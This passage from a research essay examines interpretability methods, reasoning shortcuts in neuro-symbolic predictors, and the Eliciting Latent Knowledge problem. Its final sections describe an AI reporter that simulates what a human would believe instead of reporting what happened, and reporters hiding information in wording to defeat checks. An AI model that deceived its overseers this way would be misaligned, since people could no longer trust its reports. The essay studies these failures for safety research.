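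Lee and Kondor also prove that models with nearly equal outputs have nearly linearly related states. This is compatible with the negative result because the two results use different measures of "nearly equal". Lee and Kondor compare the scores, where a gap for a very unlikely label counts as much as a gap for the likeliest one. The KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely labels. Suppose two classifiers are practically certain that a picture shows a truck. One gives "ship" a probability of e^−20 and "horse" e^−30, and the other does the reverse. Their log-probabilities for each of these labels differ by 10, but their KL divergence is only about 0.00000002. The outputs still contain the information about whether a truck is more like a ship or a horse, but in probabilities too small to notice.

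Lee and Kondor's bound on the mismatch between states is ε²/σ², where ε² limits the average squared gap between the scores and σ is the strength of the readout's response in the direction where it is weakest. In the construction with shuffled labels, lengthening the readout vectors increases ε and σ in proportion, so the bound does not tighten. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that models close in this sense have similar states. The guarantee is useful only when the distance is below 1/(2d), where d is the number of dimensions. For a model with 1,000 dimensions, that threshold is 0.0005.

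So equal outputs guarantee similar internals only if "outputs" means the complete list of scores. Even then, the guarantee covers only the last step and holds only up to a linear transformation. A tester who collects "true" and "false" verdicts has far less information than the complete list of scores.

### The inside has many descriptions too

These results are consistent with the view that internal evidence could reveal something that behaviour does not. The main objection to the internal-processing view is that internal evidence may also fit several descriptions of a model's processing, and so leave the same problem unsolved.

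Among people who study mechanisms, the most common standard for whether a network really carries out an algorithm comes from the theory of causal abstraction. A causal abstraction pairs each of the algorithm's variables, such as "the sorted list", with some part of the network's activations, using a map that gives the variable's value for any state of that part. The pairing is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always lead to the same output.

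Researchers usually test whether an algorithm describes a network's processing by swapping activations between cases. In a constructed example, an algorithm uses a photograph and a sensor log to determine whether the door is locked, stores the result in a variable, and uses that variable to judge the claim that the door is locked. The tester runs the network on a case with an open door, but replaces the activations matched to the variable with those from a case with a locked door. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the answer changes to "true". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result.

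A perfect score may not show whether the variable is about the door or the sensor. To tell which, swapping needs cases where the door's state and the sensor's reading differ, just as purely behavioural tests do.

Even with the inputs fixed and every swap tested, several algorithms can pass the test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, and was trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one input is true. If the inputs are "the front door is locked" and "the back door is locked", the output is true if exactly one door is locked. Someone can work this out with a conjunction, "at least one is locked, and not both", or with a disjunction, "the front is locked and the back isn't, or the back is locked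 and the front isn't". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for "exclusive or" that a network of this depth could follow.

They then searched for explanations in two directions. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits, which are subsets of its units and connections that give all the right answers on their own. They counted the ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates consistently with their activations, and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two candidates and looked for parts of the network that matched their variables. They found 159 matches with a perfect score on every swap, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

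Méloux and colleagues did not count swapping 0 and 1 as a new interpretation, so the ambiguity between AND and OR, which depends on whether 1 or 0 means "true", did not inflate these numbers. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

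These networks are very small and their tasks are easy. An "exclusive or" has only four input combinations to constrain an explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more with its units, so it might have far fewer good explanations per unit. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale has to show why.

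*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that a researcher can align any network with any algorithm if the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be any function. The paper reports an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% for untrained networks with random connection strengths.

As a rough illustration, suppose a layer's activations only distinguish one input from another, like serial numbers. A sufficiently complicated map can list which serial numbers count as "door locked" and which as "door open". When the test changes the variable, the map supplies a serial number that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Every swap then succeeds, even though the knowledge about the door is in the map. The researcher has in effect attached a lookup table like Block's to the network.

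### Restricting the maps and comparing interpretations

The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps. Most work on causal abstraction already assumes that networks encode information linearly, so that a variable corresponds to a direction in the activations. This restriction prevents the map from performing the computation that researchers are looking for in the network. But researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network encodes in another way, and if they allow all maps, they learn nothing from a match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named after this problem.

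Lee and Kondor give a principled reason for the restriction at the final layer, where affine probes can find the same features in any two models with the same scores. They don't claim that it applies to earlier layers. Restricting the maps also doesn't make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues read each unit in their circuits separately and only divided its activations into a range for 0 and a range for 1. They still found hundreds of interpretations per circuit, and preferring the simplest left more than one.

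One can also deny that an explanation must be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the same motions in different terms, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Similarly, an explanation of a network might be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues discuss this position sympathetically, and such an explanation would satisfy a building manager who wants to know whether the system will notice an open door. But this is a poor defence of the internal-processing view, because if the network computes a conjunction and a disjunction equally well, its processing can't determine which of the two it is judging.

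Sun and Toneva's approach is more promising. They ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying the interpretation. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Many explanations of a network that seem different could then be the same explanation in different words.

The method estimates equivalence from samples because nobody can examine every possible network. It makes a variant of each of two models by altering parts that don't affect the model's performance on the task. It then checks whether each model's internal states are more like those of its own variant or those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. If the two models share an interpretation, the other model should be closer about half the time. A score called congruity is 1 in that case and falls to 0 if each model is always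 closer to its own variant.

They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. Networks that shared an algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks that used different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score therefore reflected both the specific algorithm and its broader type.

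The method also worked reasonably well on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier research had found that they use different circuits to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". On this task, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This is good evidence that internal differences can be real and measurable even when behaviour is almost the same. But the method has two weaknesses as a way to identify judgments. First, Sun and Toneva could make variants of the language models only by knowing which parts were irrelevant to the task, and they took this from earlier searches for circuits, which may not have unique answers. Second, congruity only compares systems, so a tester who found that a new system works like a reference system could conclude that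 the new one judges the door only if she already knew that the reference system does.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that propositional interpretability can't get that knowledge from activations alone. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.

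Suppose a model that controls a delivery robot treats "The front door is locked" as true and sends the robot round to the back. The model may believe the door is locked, or it may only be accepting this because the detour has no downside, and would check the door if an urgent parcel were waiting. In both cases a state inside the model carries the information "front door locked" and guides its plans. To find out which attitude the model has, the tester has to change the stakes and the evidence separately and see when the robot's route changes. Training a classifier on activations from ordinary deliveries won't reveal this, because the two attitudes occur together on those deliveries.

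The same problem affects the content of an attitude. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe trained to find what a model takes to be true may instead find what experts widely believe, if the training examples don't separate the two. They also mention a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers had to choose how to describe the squares before a probe could find anything, and the results were very different depending on whether they described the squares by colour (black or white) or by owner (the player whose turn it was or the opponent).

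The other methods also rely on behaviour. A circuit counts as an explanation only if it reproduces the network's answers, and interchange intervention accuracy measures whether the answers change as predicted. The strongest evidence for Concept Lens is that swapping one concept for another changes the model's answers.

A defender of the internal-processing view can accept all of this. Needing behaviour to find out what a system judges doesn't mean that behaviour determines what it judges, just as needing a thermometer to measure temperature doesn't make temperature a fact about thermometers. Chalmers describes his programme as interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour together, and Friedman and Duede want to combine internal tools with demanding behavioural tests in many settings. Block's machine shows why the internal tools are still needed, since an hour of excellent conversation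 would never reveal the table inside it.

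## How trained systems get correct labels from wrong concepts

Nobody will ever build Block's machine, but researchers have built systems that reach correct answers through the wrong concepts, and have measured how wrong those concepts are. In the clearest cases, the designers wrote the system's logic and fixed it in advance, so the meanings of "not" and "or" are settled, and any doubt about the system's judgments concerns the concepts that the logic works on.

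### Neuro-symbolic predictors

A neuro-symbolic predictor combines a neural network with logical rules. It works in two steps:

1. The network, called the concept extractor, reads an input such as a photograph and outputs values for a list of named concepts, for example "pedestrian: true, red light: false".
2. Fixed rules infer a label from these values, for example "stop".

Training examples usually contain only inputs and correct labels and don't record which photographs show a pedestrian. When the rules produce a wrong label, the training procedure adjusts the extractor, which gradually settles on concept values that lead the rules to the right label.

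Designers like this arrangement because the rules keep the system's decisions within limits such as traffic law, and because the concept values explain each decision in words. Both benefits depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues observe in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) that people tend to assume this, because a symbol in an ordinary logic program does mean what its name suggests. In a trained predictor, "red light" is only a name somebody gave to one of the network's outputs. Nothing in the training makes the output match the name unless a mismatch would produce a wrong label.

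### Remappings that leave every label unchanged

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as an extractor that fits the training labels as well as any extractor could, although its concepts differ from the true ones. A simplified version of their mathematics needs three symbols. Let g be the true concept values for an input, α(g) the values that the extractor outputs, and β the function by which the rules turn concept values into a label. The system gets every training label right if

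β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g in the training data. The intended extractor has α(g) = g. Any other α that satisfies the equation is a reasoning shortcut, and counting the shortcuts means counting these functions. The count assumes that each input settles its true concepts, that the rules give exactly one label for each combination of concepts, and that the designers have listed the right concepts.

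In this constructed example, the inputs are pairs of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The training set contains many pictures but only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. One extractor reads each picture separately. It can read a 4 as any digit from 0 to 9 if it reads a 5 as 9 minus that digit, which gives 10 possibilities. It can read a 3 as any digit from 0 to 5 if it reads a 2 as 5 minus that digit, which gives 6. So 10 × 6 = 60 ways of reading the four digits fit the data, but only one is right. One of the wrong ways reads 4 as 9, 5 as 0, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

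A million more pictures of the same two sums would rule out none of the 60 readings, but a new sum can rule out most of them. Adding "4 and 2 give 6" connects the two original sums and leaves 6 readings. Adding "4 and 4 give 8" as well leaves only the intended one.

In the digit example, the training set left out most sums. Shortcuts can also survive a training set with nothing missing. Suppose that a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. With two concepts, a street can be in four states:

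| True state | Correct action | What the extractor may report |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian, no red light | go | only this state |
| Red light only | stop | any of the three "stop" states |
| Pedestrian only | stop | any of the three "stop" states |
| Pedestrian and red light | stop | any of the three "stop" states |

The car acts correctly under 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings, 26 of which are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights. Another reports "red light only" in all three "stop" states, so the "red light" output is true whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the "pedestrian" output is never true. The "red light" output then follows a disjunction, although its name suggests a plain predication, so a shortcut can change the logical form of a judgment as well as its subject.

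The four judgments about the locked door differed once someone tampered with the sensor, but no street scene can separate these 27 remappings by the car's action, because they all lead to the right action in all four states. More training data of this kind therefore won't rule any of them out.

The difference appears when someone reuses the extractor. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting it in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency and has to stop only for pedestrians. If the extractor reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance doesn't stop for them.

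Suppose instead that the training set includes emergency trips with the correct actions, and that the system always knows when there is an emergency. An empty street with a red light is now the only state that requires "stop" on an ordinary trip and "go" in an emergency, so the extractor has to report it correctly. The two states with a pedestrian require "stop" on both kinds of trip, so the extractor can still report each of them as either one. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 remappings, all of which recognise pedestrians correctly. They differ only in how they report the light's colour when a pedestrian is in the road, which neither rule requires the system to know.

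### Label scores beside concept scores

Marconato and colleagues tested three well-known predictors. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each label from the probabilities of the concepts. Logic Tensor Networks replace "true" and "false" with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Semantic Loss penalises a network during training for concept values that break the rules, and uses a separate network layer to predict the label.

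In one task, MNIST-EvenOdd, the system adds two handwritten digits, but the training set has only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. In another, BDD-OIA, the system decides which of four actions are possible in frames from real driving scenes, and the rules connect these actions to 21 concepts. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's reports that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 100%.

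| Task and system | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 71.4% | 39.4% |

A system that guessed digits at random would be right about a tenth of the time, so concept scores near zero indicate a systematic error. The systems distinguished the digits well enough to get most sums right but gave almost every digit the wrong name.

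The driving result is harder to interpret because even systems that also learned from concept labels scored only about 60% to 62% on the concepts. Much of the shortfall therefore probably comes from poor labels or from the difficulty of recognising the concepts in real frames. The remaining 20 points or so are a better estimate of how much concept scores drop when systems train without concept labels.

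Complete data did not solve the problem in practice either. In one task, the systems had to determine whether three bits contained an odd number of ones, and the training set covered all eight combinations. Marconato and colleagues kept 30 well-trained runs of each system, and every run had learned a shortcut. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives the number of remappings available in this task as 65,536. Four combinations are odd and four are even, and the extractor can report each as any of the four with the same label, which makes 4⁴ × 4⁴ remappings.

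### Symmetries in the rules

"Pedestrian or red light" is true in the same situations as "red light or pedestrian", so the rule can't prevent a system from swapping the two concepts. The ambulance rule helps because it treats them differently.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) generalise this idea in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They treat the rules and training sums as constraints on how the concepts can be read, and ask whether exactly one reading satisfies them. They mainly consider one-to-one readings, in which no two concepts get the same name.

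Their first example uses the digits 0 to 3 and two sums, "0 and 3 give 3" and "1 and 2 give 3". Eight one-to-one readings of the digits fit, because both sums still hold if the system swaps 1 and 2, swaps 0 and 3, or exchanges one pair for the other. Telling the system how to read 1 leaves two readings, and telling it how to read 0 as well leaves one.

A designer might check for shortcuts by swapping each pair of concepts in turn and seeing whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task with a unique one-to-one reading always passes this check, but a task can pass it and still have shortcuts. Suppose the concepts are the hours 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock, where 0 comes after 2, and the only rules are that 1 comes after 0 and 2 comes after 1. Swapping any two hours breaks these rules, so the task passes. But reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 is a shortcut that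 keeps the rules, because it moves every hour one step round the clock.

Symmetry doesn't explain every shortcut. In a task called MNIST-Half, the training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A system can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 is 5 and 3 + 3 is 6. This reading isn't a rearrangement of the concepts, because it treats both 2 and 4 as 3. Similarly, only 6 of the 27 remappings in the driving example are one-to-one. Finding a symmetry proves that a task has shortcuts, but a task can have them even when no symmetry is found.

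Takemura and colleagues therefore also wrote a program that searches directly for alternative readings, and tried it on eight tasks from rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts. It found 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd, only one of which was one-to-one. For BDD-OIA, it stopped at its limit of 10,000. That search used only a few invented driving examples, and more examples could have lowered the number but not raised it. To remove the shortcuts, they fixed the meaning of one concept at a time. Fixing one or two concepts was enough for the arithmetic tasks, but BDD-OIA required all 21, so the rules saved no labelling work there.

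The search took less than a second on each task, but it may be slower on others. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient for every set of rules.

Training may not find the intended reading even when it is the only one that fits. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, added the sum 0 + 2 = 2 to MNIST-Half. To fit this sum, a model must read 2 as 2, which also settles how it must read 3 and 4. The share of digits read correctly rose from 41% to 97% for the predictor NeurASP. For their own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix, it rose from 41% to 68%, and passed 99% only after they added two more sums.

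Four other systems, including DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, stayed below 30% however many sums the researchers added. Any system that fits the original four sums has to read 0 and 1 correctly, and these make up about 41% of the test digits. The four systems scored below that level, so their concepts are wrong because they failed to learn the sums, not because of a reasoning shortcut.

### Rules that a system satisfies vacuously

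Frege's "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a system can satisfy such a rule by never outputting P. Takemura and Inoue call this a constraint satisfaction shortcut and credit Zenan Li and colleagues with identifying it.

The test used a digit classifier that had labels for every digit except 6. Its only guidance about sixes was the rule that if a picture turned upside down is a 9, the picture is a 6. The rule was meant to teach the classifier that a 6 looks like an upside-down 9. But the classifier can also satisfy the rule by never classifying an upside-down picture as a 9. The results for test pictures of sixes were as follows:

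| System | Upside-down 6 not classified as 9 | 6 classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network without the rule | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Matrix method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

Without the rule, the plain network classified about two thirds of the upside-down sixes as nines, so the "if" part of the rule was true often enough for the network to learn from it. With Semantic Loss, the network satisfied the rule every time but never recognised a six. DeepStochLog, which uses a kind of probabilistic grammar, and the matrix method learned what the designers intended, though the matrix method recognised only 42.4% of sixes in a second collection of handwritten digits.

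This failure is easier to detect than the driving shortcuts because the system also gives wrong answers, which a few labelled sixes would expose. It is dangerous mainly when designers measure only how often a system obeys its rules. Suppose a door system must obey the rule "if the sensor is faulty, do not answer 'locked'". Perfect compliance is uninformative if the system never reports a faulty sensor, so the designers also need to know how often it reports one.

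### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to label the concepts themselves. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* gives formulas for the number of remappings that would remain in the driving example with concept labels, with reconstruction, or with both. In reconstruction, a second network must rebuild the input from the extractor's output, so the extractor can't give two different states the same description.

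| Added to the training | Remappings left |
|---|---|
| More ordinary trips | 27 |
| Concept labels for one "stop" state | 9 |
| Perfect reconstruction | 6 |
| Emergency trips | 4 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels for one "stop" state | 2 |
| Concept labels for all three "stop" states | 1 |

Concept labels remove every shortcut if they cover every combination of concept values, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept, and 21 such concepts have about two million. Partial labelling can achieve very little. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1% when Marconato and colleagues labelled only the digits 4 and 9, and also when they only rewarded the system for using all ten digits about equally often. Doing both raised DeepProbLog's score to 88.0%, but Semantic Loss's to only 41.5%. On BDD-OIA, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept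 score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its label score from 71.4% to 68.2%.

Marconato and colleagues prove that training on several tasks with the same concepts has the same effect as joining the tasks' rules with "and", so a remapping of the concepts remains possible only if it gives the right labels in every task. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, all three systems had concept scores of 0.0% when they learned only the sums, and between 37.6% and 78.1% when they learned only the products. When they learned both, the scores were at least 98.3%. This approach requires finding a second task that depends on the same concepts in a different way, and collecting labels for it.

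**Reconstruction** needs no extra labels, but it can't rule out swapped concepts. If an extractor labels every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian, the network that redraws the image can learn to draw a pedestrian when it receives "red light". On MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction alone left all three concept scores at 0.1% or lower. Reconstruction is also difficult with complicated images.

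If the same network reads each of the three bits separately, it can keep every bit, flip every bit, always answer 0, or always answer 1. Only keeping every bit gives the right answer for all eight combinations. With this kind of restriction, known as disentanglement, the share of runs with shortcuts fell from 100% to zero on the three-bit task, and from between 83% and 100% to zero on digit addition with all 100 pairs.

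The restriction would also leave only the intended remapping in the driving example if the "red light" output depended only on red lights and the "pedestrian" output only on pedestrians. But that separation is most of what the designers were trying to achieve, and it is harder to get when a pedestrian and a traffic light usually appear in the same image than when each digit has its own. The restriction also wasn't enough when the data were incomplete, because the systems that scored near zero on MNIST-EvenOdd already processed each digit separately.

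**Ensembles that expose uncertainty.** Designers can try to expose uncertainty in a system's concepts instead of removing shortcuts. They train several extractors and average their outputs. If an ensemble covered the 27 driving remappings evenly, then for any "stop" scene two thirds of its members would predict a pedestrian and two thirds a red light, but all of them would predict "stop". Designers can use the disagreement to identify which concepts need labels.

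A single extractor often can't represent this uncertainty. DeepProbLog treats the probabilities of its concepts as independent. If it gave "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 2/3 each, it would give "neither" a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and "stop" a probability of only 8/9. Training pushes the probability of "stop" towards 1, which it can reach only if "pedestrian" or "red light" also has a probability of 1. Takemura and colleagues report that Emile van Krieken and others demonstrated this limitation in 2025.

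An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train as a single model. Its members must also learn different remappings, because if they all learn the same shortcut, they will agree on the wrong concepts. Even a good ensemble doesn't show which member is right. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes an existing method of this kind, BEARS, as a way to warn users about shortcuts and help them collect useful concept labels.

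**Prototypes.** Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own remedy makes a few concept labels go further:

1. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which places it at a point in an abstract space.
2. For each concept, the average position of the labelled examples becomes the concept's prototype.
3. The system gives a new picture a probability for each concept according to how near the picture is to each prototype.
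4. Training adjusts the positions to fit the rules, and each adjustment also depends on these distances.

With one labelled picture per digit, DeepProbLog's concept score on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4% to 96%. The labels alone don't account for this gain, because the score was only 55% when Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained an ordinary extractor on the labelled pictures and more than 150 altered copies before using the rules. On Kand-Logic, a task about coloured shapes, prototypes raised the score from 25% to 94%. The ordinary extractor with the extra training reached 91%, so the labels account for most of the gain on that task.

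The method assumes that pictures of the same concept end up close together, which is plausible for digits and simple shapes but less so for street scenes. On BDD-OIA, with 126 fully labelled frames, the concept score rose only from 8% to 16%. The starting point is far below the 39.4% that Marconato and colleagues reported, so the two papers' driving scores are not comparable. Missing labels also lowered the score on Kand-Logic, from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled example and to 42% when two had none. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues still lists finding an effective remedy that doesn't require heavy labelling as an open problem.

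### Systems without a fixed rule layer

A language model has no fixed rules linking its concepts to its answers and no list of named outputs such as "red light", so the counts above don't apply to it directly. Takemura and colleagues leave systems without explicit rules to future work. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues expected shortcuts to affect fully neural systems with few concept labels, but did not test this.

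The equation behind the counts still suggests that more remappings could give correct answers if the system also learns the rules, because those answers constrain only the combined effect of its concepts and rules. In the driving example, the system could describe the empty street as any of the four states and each "stop" scene as any of the other three, then learn rules to match. That gives 4 × 27 = 108 remappings instead of 27.

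A language model learns from text about many subjects, and each use of a concept is somewhat like another task. Adding one rule reduced the number of remappings from 27 to 4, so thousands of different uses might make a swap between pedestrians and red lights very unlikely. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on an analogy with small systems and is weakest for concepts that coincide in nearly all text, as a locked door and a sensor reading of "locked" might in a building's records.

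In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the rules compute "stop" from the outputs called "pedestrian" and "red light", so checking those outputs against the photograph shows which concepts produced the decision. A language model, by contrast, may use separate processing to output "stop" and to answer correctly that there is a pedestrian. The second answer shows that the model can recognise a pedestrian, but the model may have output "stop" for another reason.

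## Answers about the world and answers about what people would say

In the driving example, a shortcut substituted one feature of the street for another. A system that learns from people's answers can also go wrong by learning to predict those answers instead of describing the street. One candidate judgment in the locked-door example was a prediction of this kind, that an inspector shown the records would say the door is locked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned this possibility into a research problem with a standard example.

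### The vault and the reporter

A diamond sits in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery. An AI system runs the machinery:

1. A predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next.
2. People rate how good the predicted videos look, and a model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video gets a high rating.

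Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and then feed the camera a false picture, so the predicted video would still show the diamond. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that video without somehow representing that the camera had stopped showing the room. Christiano and colleagues call such information the model's latent knowledge.

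To extract this information, the designers attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenarios simple enough that people can be sure of the right answer, including some with tampering that anyone would notice.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities, but that the variables differ. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human might have a single variable for the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Two very different reporters could then give the answers people want:

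- The direct translator looks through the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond and converts its position into the human's categories.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
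| Nobody breaks in | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief hangs a crooked photograph over the lens | an obvious photograph | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera perfectly | the diamond | no | yes |

People can label the situations in the first three rows correctly, and both reporters score perfectly on them. The reporters give different answers on the perfect hack, but adding it to the training set would favour the simulator, because people who label it from the video will answer "yes". Any predictable mistake the labellers make in the easier cases also favours the simulator, since it will copy the mistake.

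### Which reporter is easier to learn

If two functions fit the training data equally well, training may produce the simpler one. The direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human's, which could be very long if the predictor represents the world in an unfamiliar way. The simulator instead uses the video to infer which situation, described in human terms, would most probably have produced these pictures. This requires the human's model of the world but no dictionary. That model may be fairly compact, since people learned it from limited experience. If the predictor already models people because they appear in its videos, the simulator could reuse that part with little added complexity.

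This argument is far from conclusive. A dictionary that translates into human concepts already contains much of the human's model, so the translator may not need to learn that model separately. Simulating a person's reasoning might also take more computation than looking up an answer the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural solution, and say only that it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training.

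They worry anyway because they want a method that works in the worst case. Their research takes the form of a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that training produces a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely, so a counterexample shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice.

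### Remedies and the counterexamples to them

One remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write labels that record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred discoverable weaknesses. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90, so finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the wrong answer, while the direct translator gets the right one.

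The breaker replies with a better simulator, which uses human concepts to draw the best conclusions it can from the video and the actions. It checks all hundred weaknesses and matches the operator's labels. It fails only when an attack relies on something missing from the human model, such as an unknown effect in transistors, and no human operator could have planned such an attack.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the missing science. But training might discover useful patterns with far fewer resources than it would take for people to understand them. Predicting how a protein folds, for example, may take much less computation than explaining why it folds that way. With limited resources, people would still know less than the predictor, and a reporter that simulated these better-educated people would still miss some attacks.

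Other remedies are meant to favour the direct translator without better labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes many of them. A simple one rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If two predicted videos are identical but the diamond is missing in one case, the simulator gives the same answer twice while the translator gives different answers. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human would consider compatible with the video. Its answers vary without depending on what happened to the diamond.

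To rule out this random reporter, several entrants proposed rewarding answers that help another AI system with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's activations. Random answers seem useless for that. However, a reporter could encode hidden information in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Designers can remove variation in wording and require mutually consistent answers, but a reporter might still encode information by choosing one consistent set of answers over another.

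Another proposal is to use continuity by penalising reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. For example, a thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen is up after about 1/500 of a second, before the camera takes its next frame. The translator answers "stolen" all ten times, while the simulator answers "stolen" nine times and then "safe". The proposal fails if the predictor stores its conclusions as something like sentences. Inserting "not" changes a sentence very little and reverses its meaning, so the translator's answers would also jump.

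Some of these failures are more serious than others. Anyone can vary the wording of an answer, so the Alignment Research Center gave only honourable mentions to proposals that a simple code could defeat. It gave prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample it had listed by then. The objections to some of these required extra pessimistic assumptions, such as that a reporter can efficiently hide information in a consistent story.

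### Interpretations that make the teacher right

A logician can describe the same difficulty without mentioning simulators. If the names and predicates in the human teacher's answers stand for parts of the predictor's internal state, then training a translator means searching for an interpretation that makes those answers true.

The intended interpretation connects "diamond" with the predictor's representation of diamonds. Another might connect it with the representation of eggs and adjust the other words to compensate, much as Putnam reinterpreted "cat" and "mat". It is easy to find some interpretation that makes the answers true. Suppose, in a constructed example, that the predictor has ten possible internal states and the teacher has answered "Is the diamond there?" for six of them. If any function from states to answers can serve as an interpretation of that sentence, 2⁴ = 16 functions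 fit the teacher's answers, because each of the four remaining states can be assigned either yes or no.

A translator can therefore be wrong even if it never alters a truth value. It may accurately report that a sentence is true under its interpretation, but have the wrong interpretation. When a person translates between two languages, speakers of both can object to a bad translation. Here only the teacher can object, so if the teacher makes a mistake, training will favour an interpretation under which the teacher is right.

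More answers and a preference for simple interpretations will remove many accidental matches. But there is also a general method for producing interpretations, and a translator that uses it is a "Gödelizer":

1. It works out what the teacher would answer.
2. It constructs an interpretation of the predictor's state under which that answer is true.

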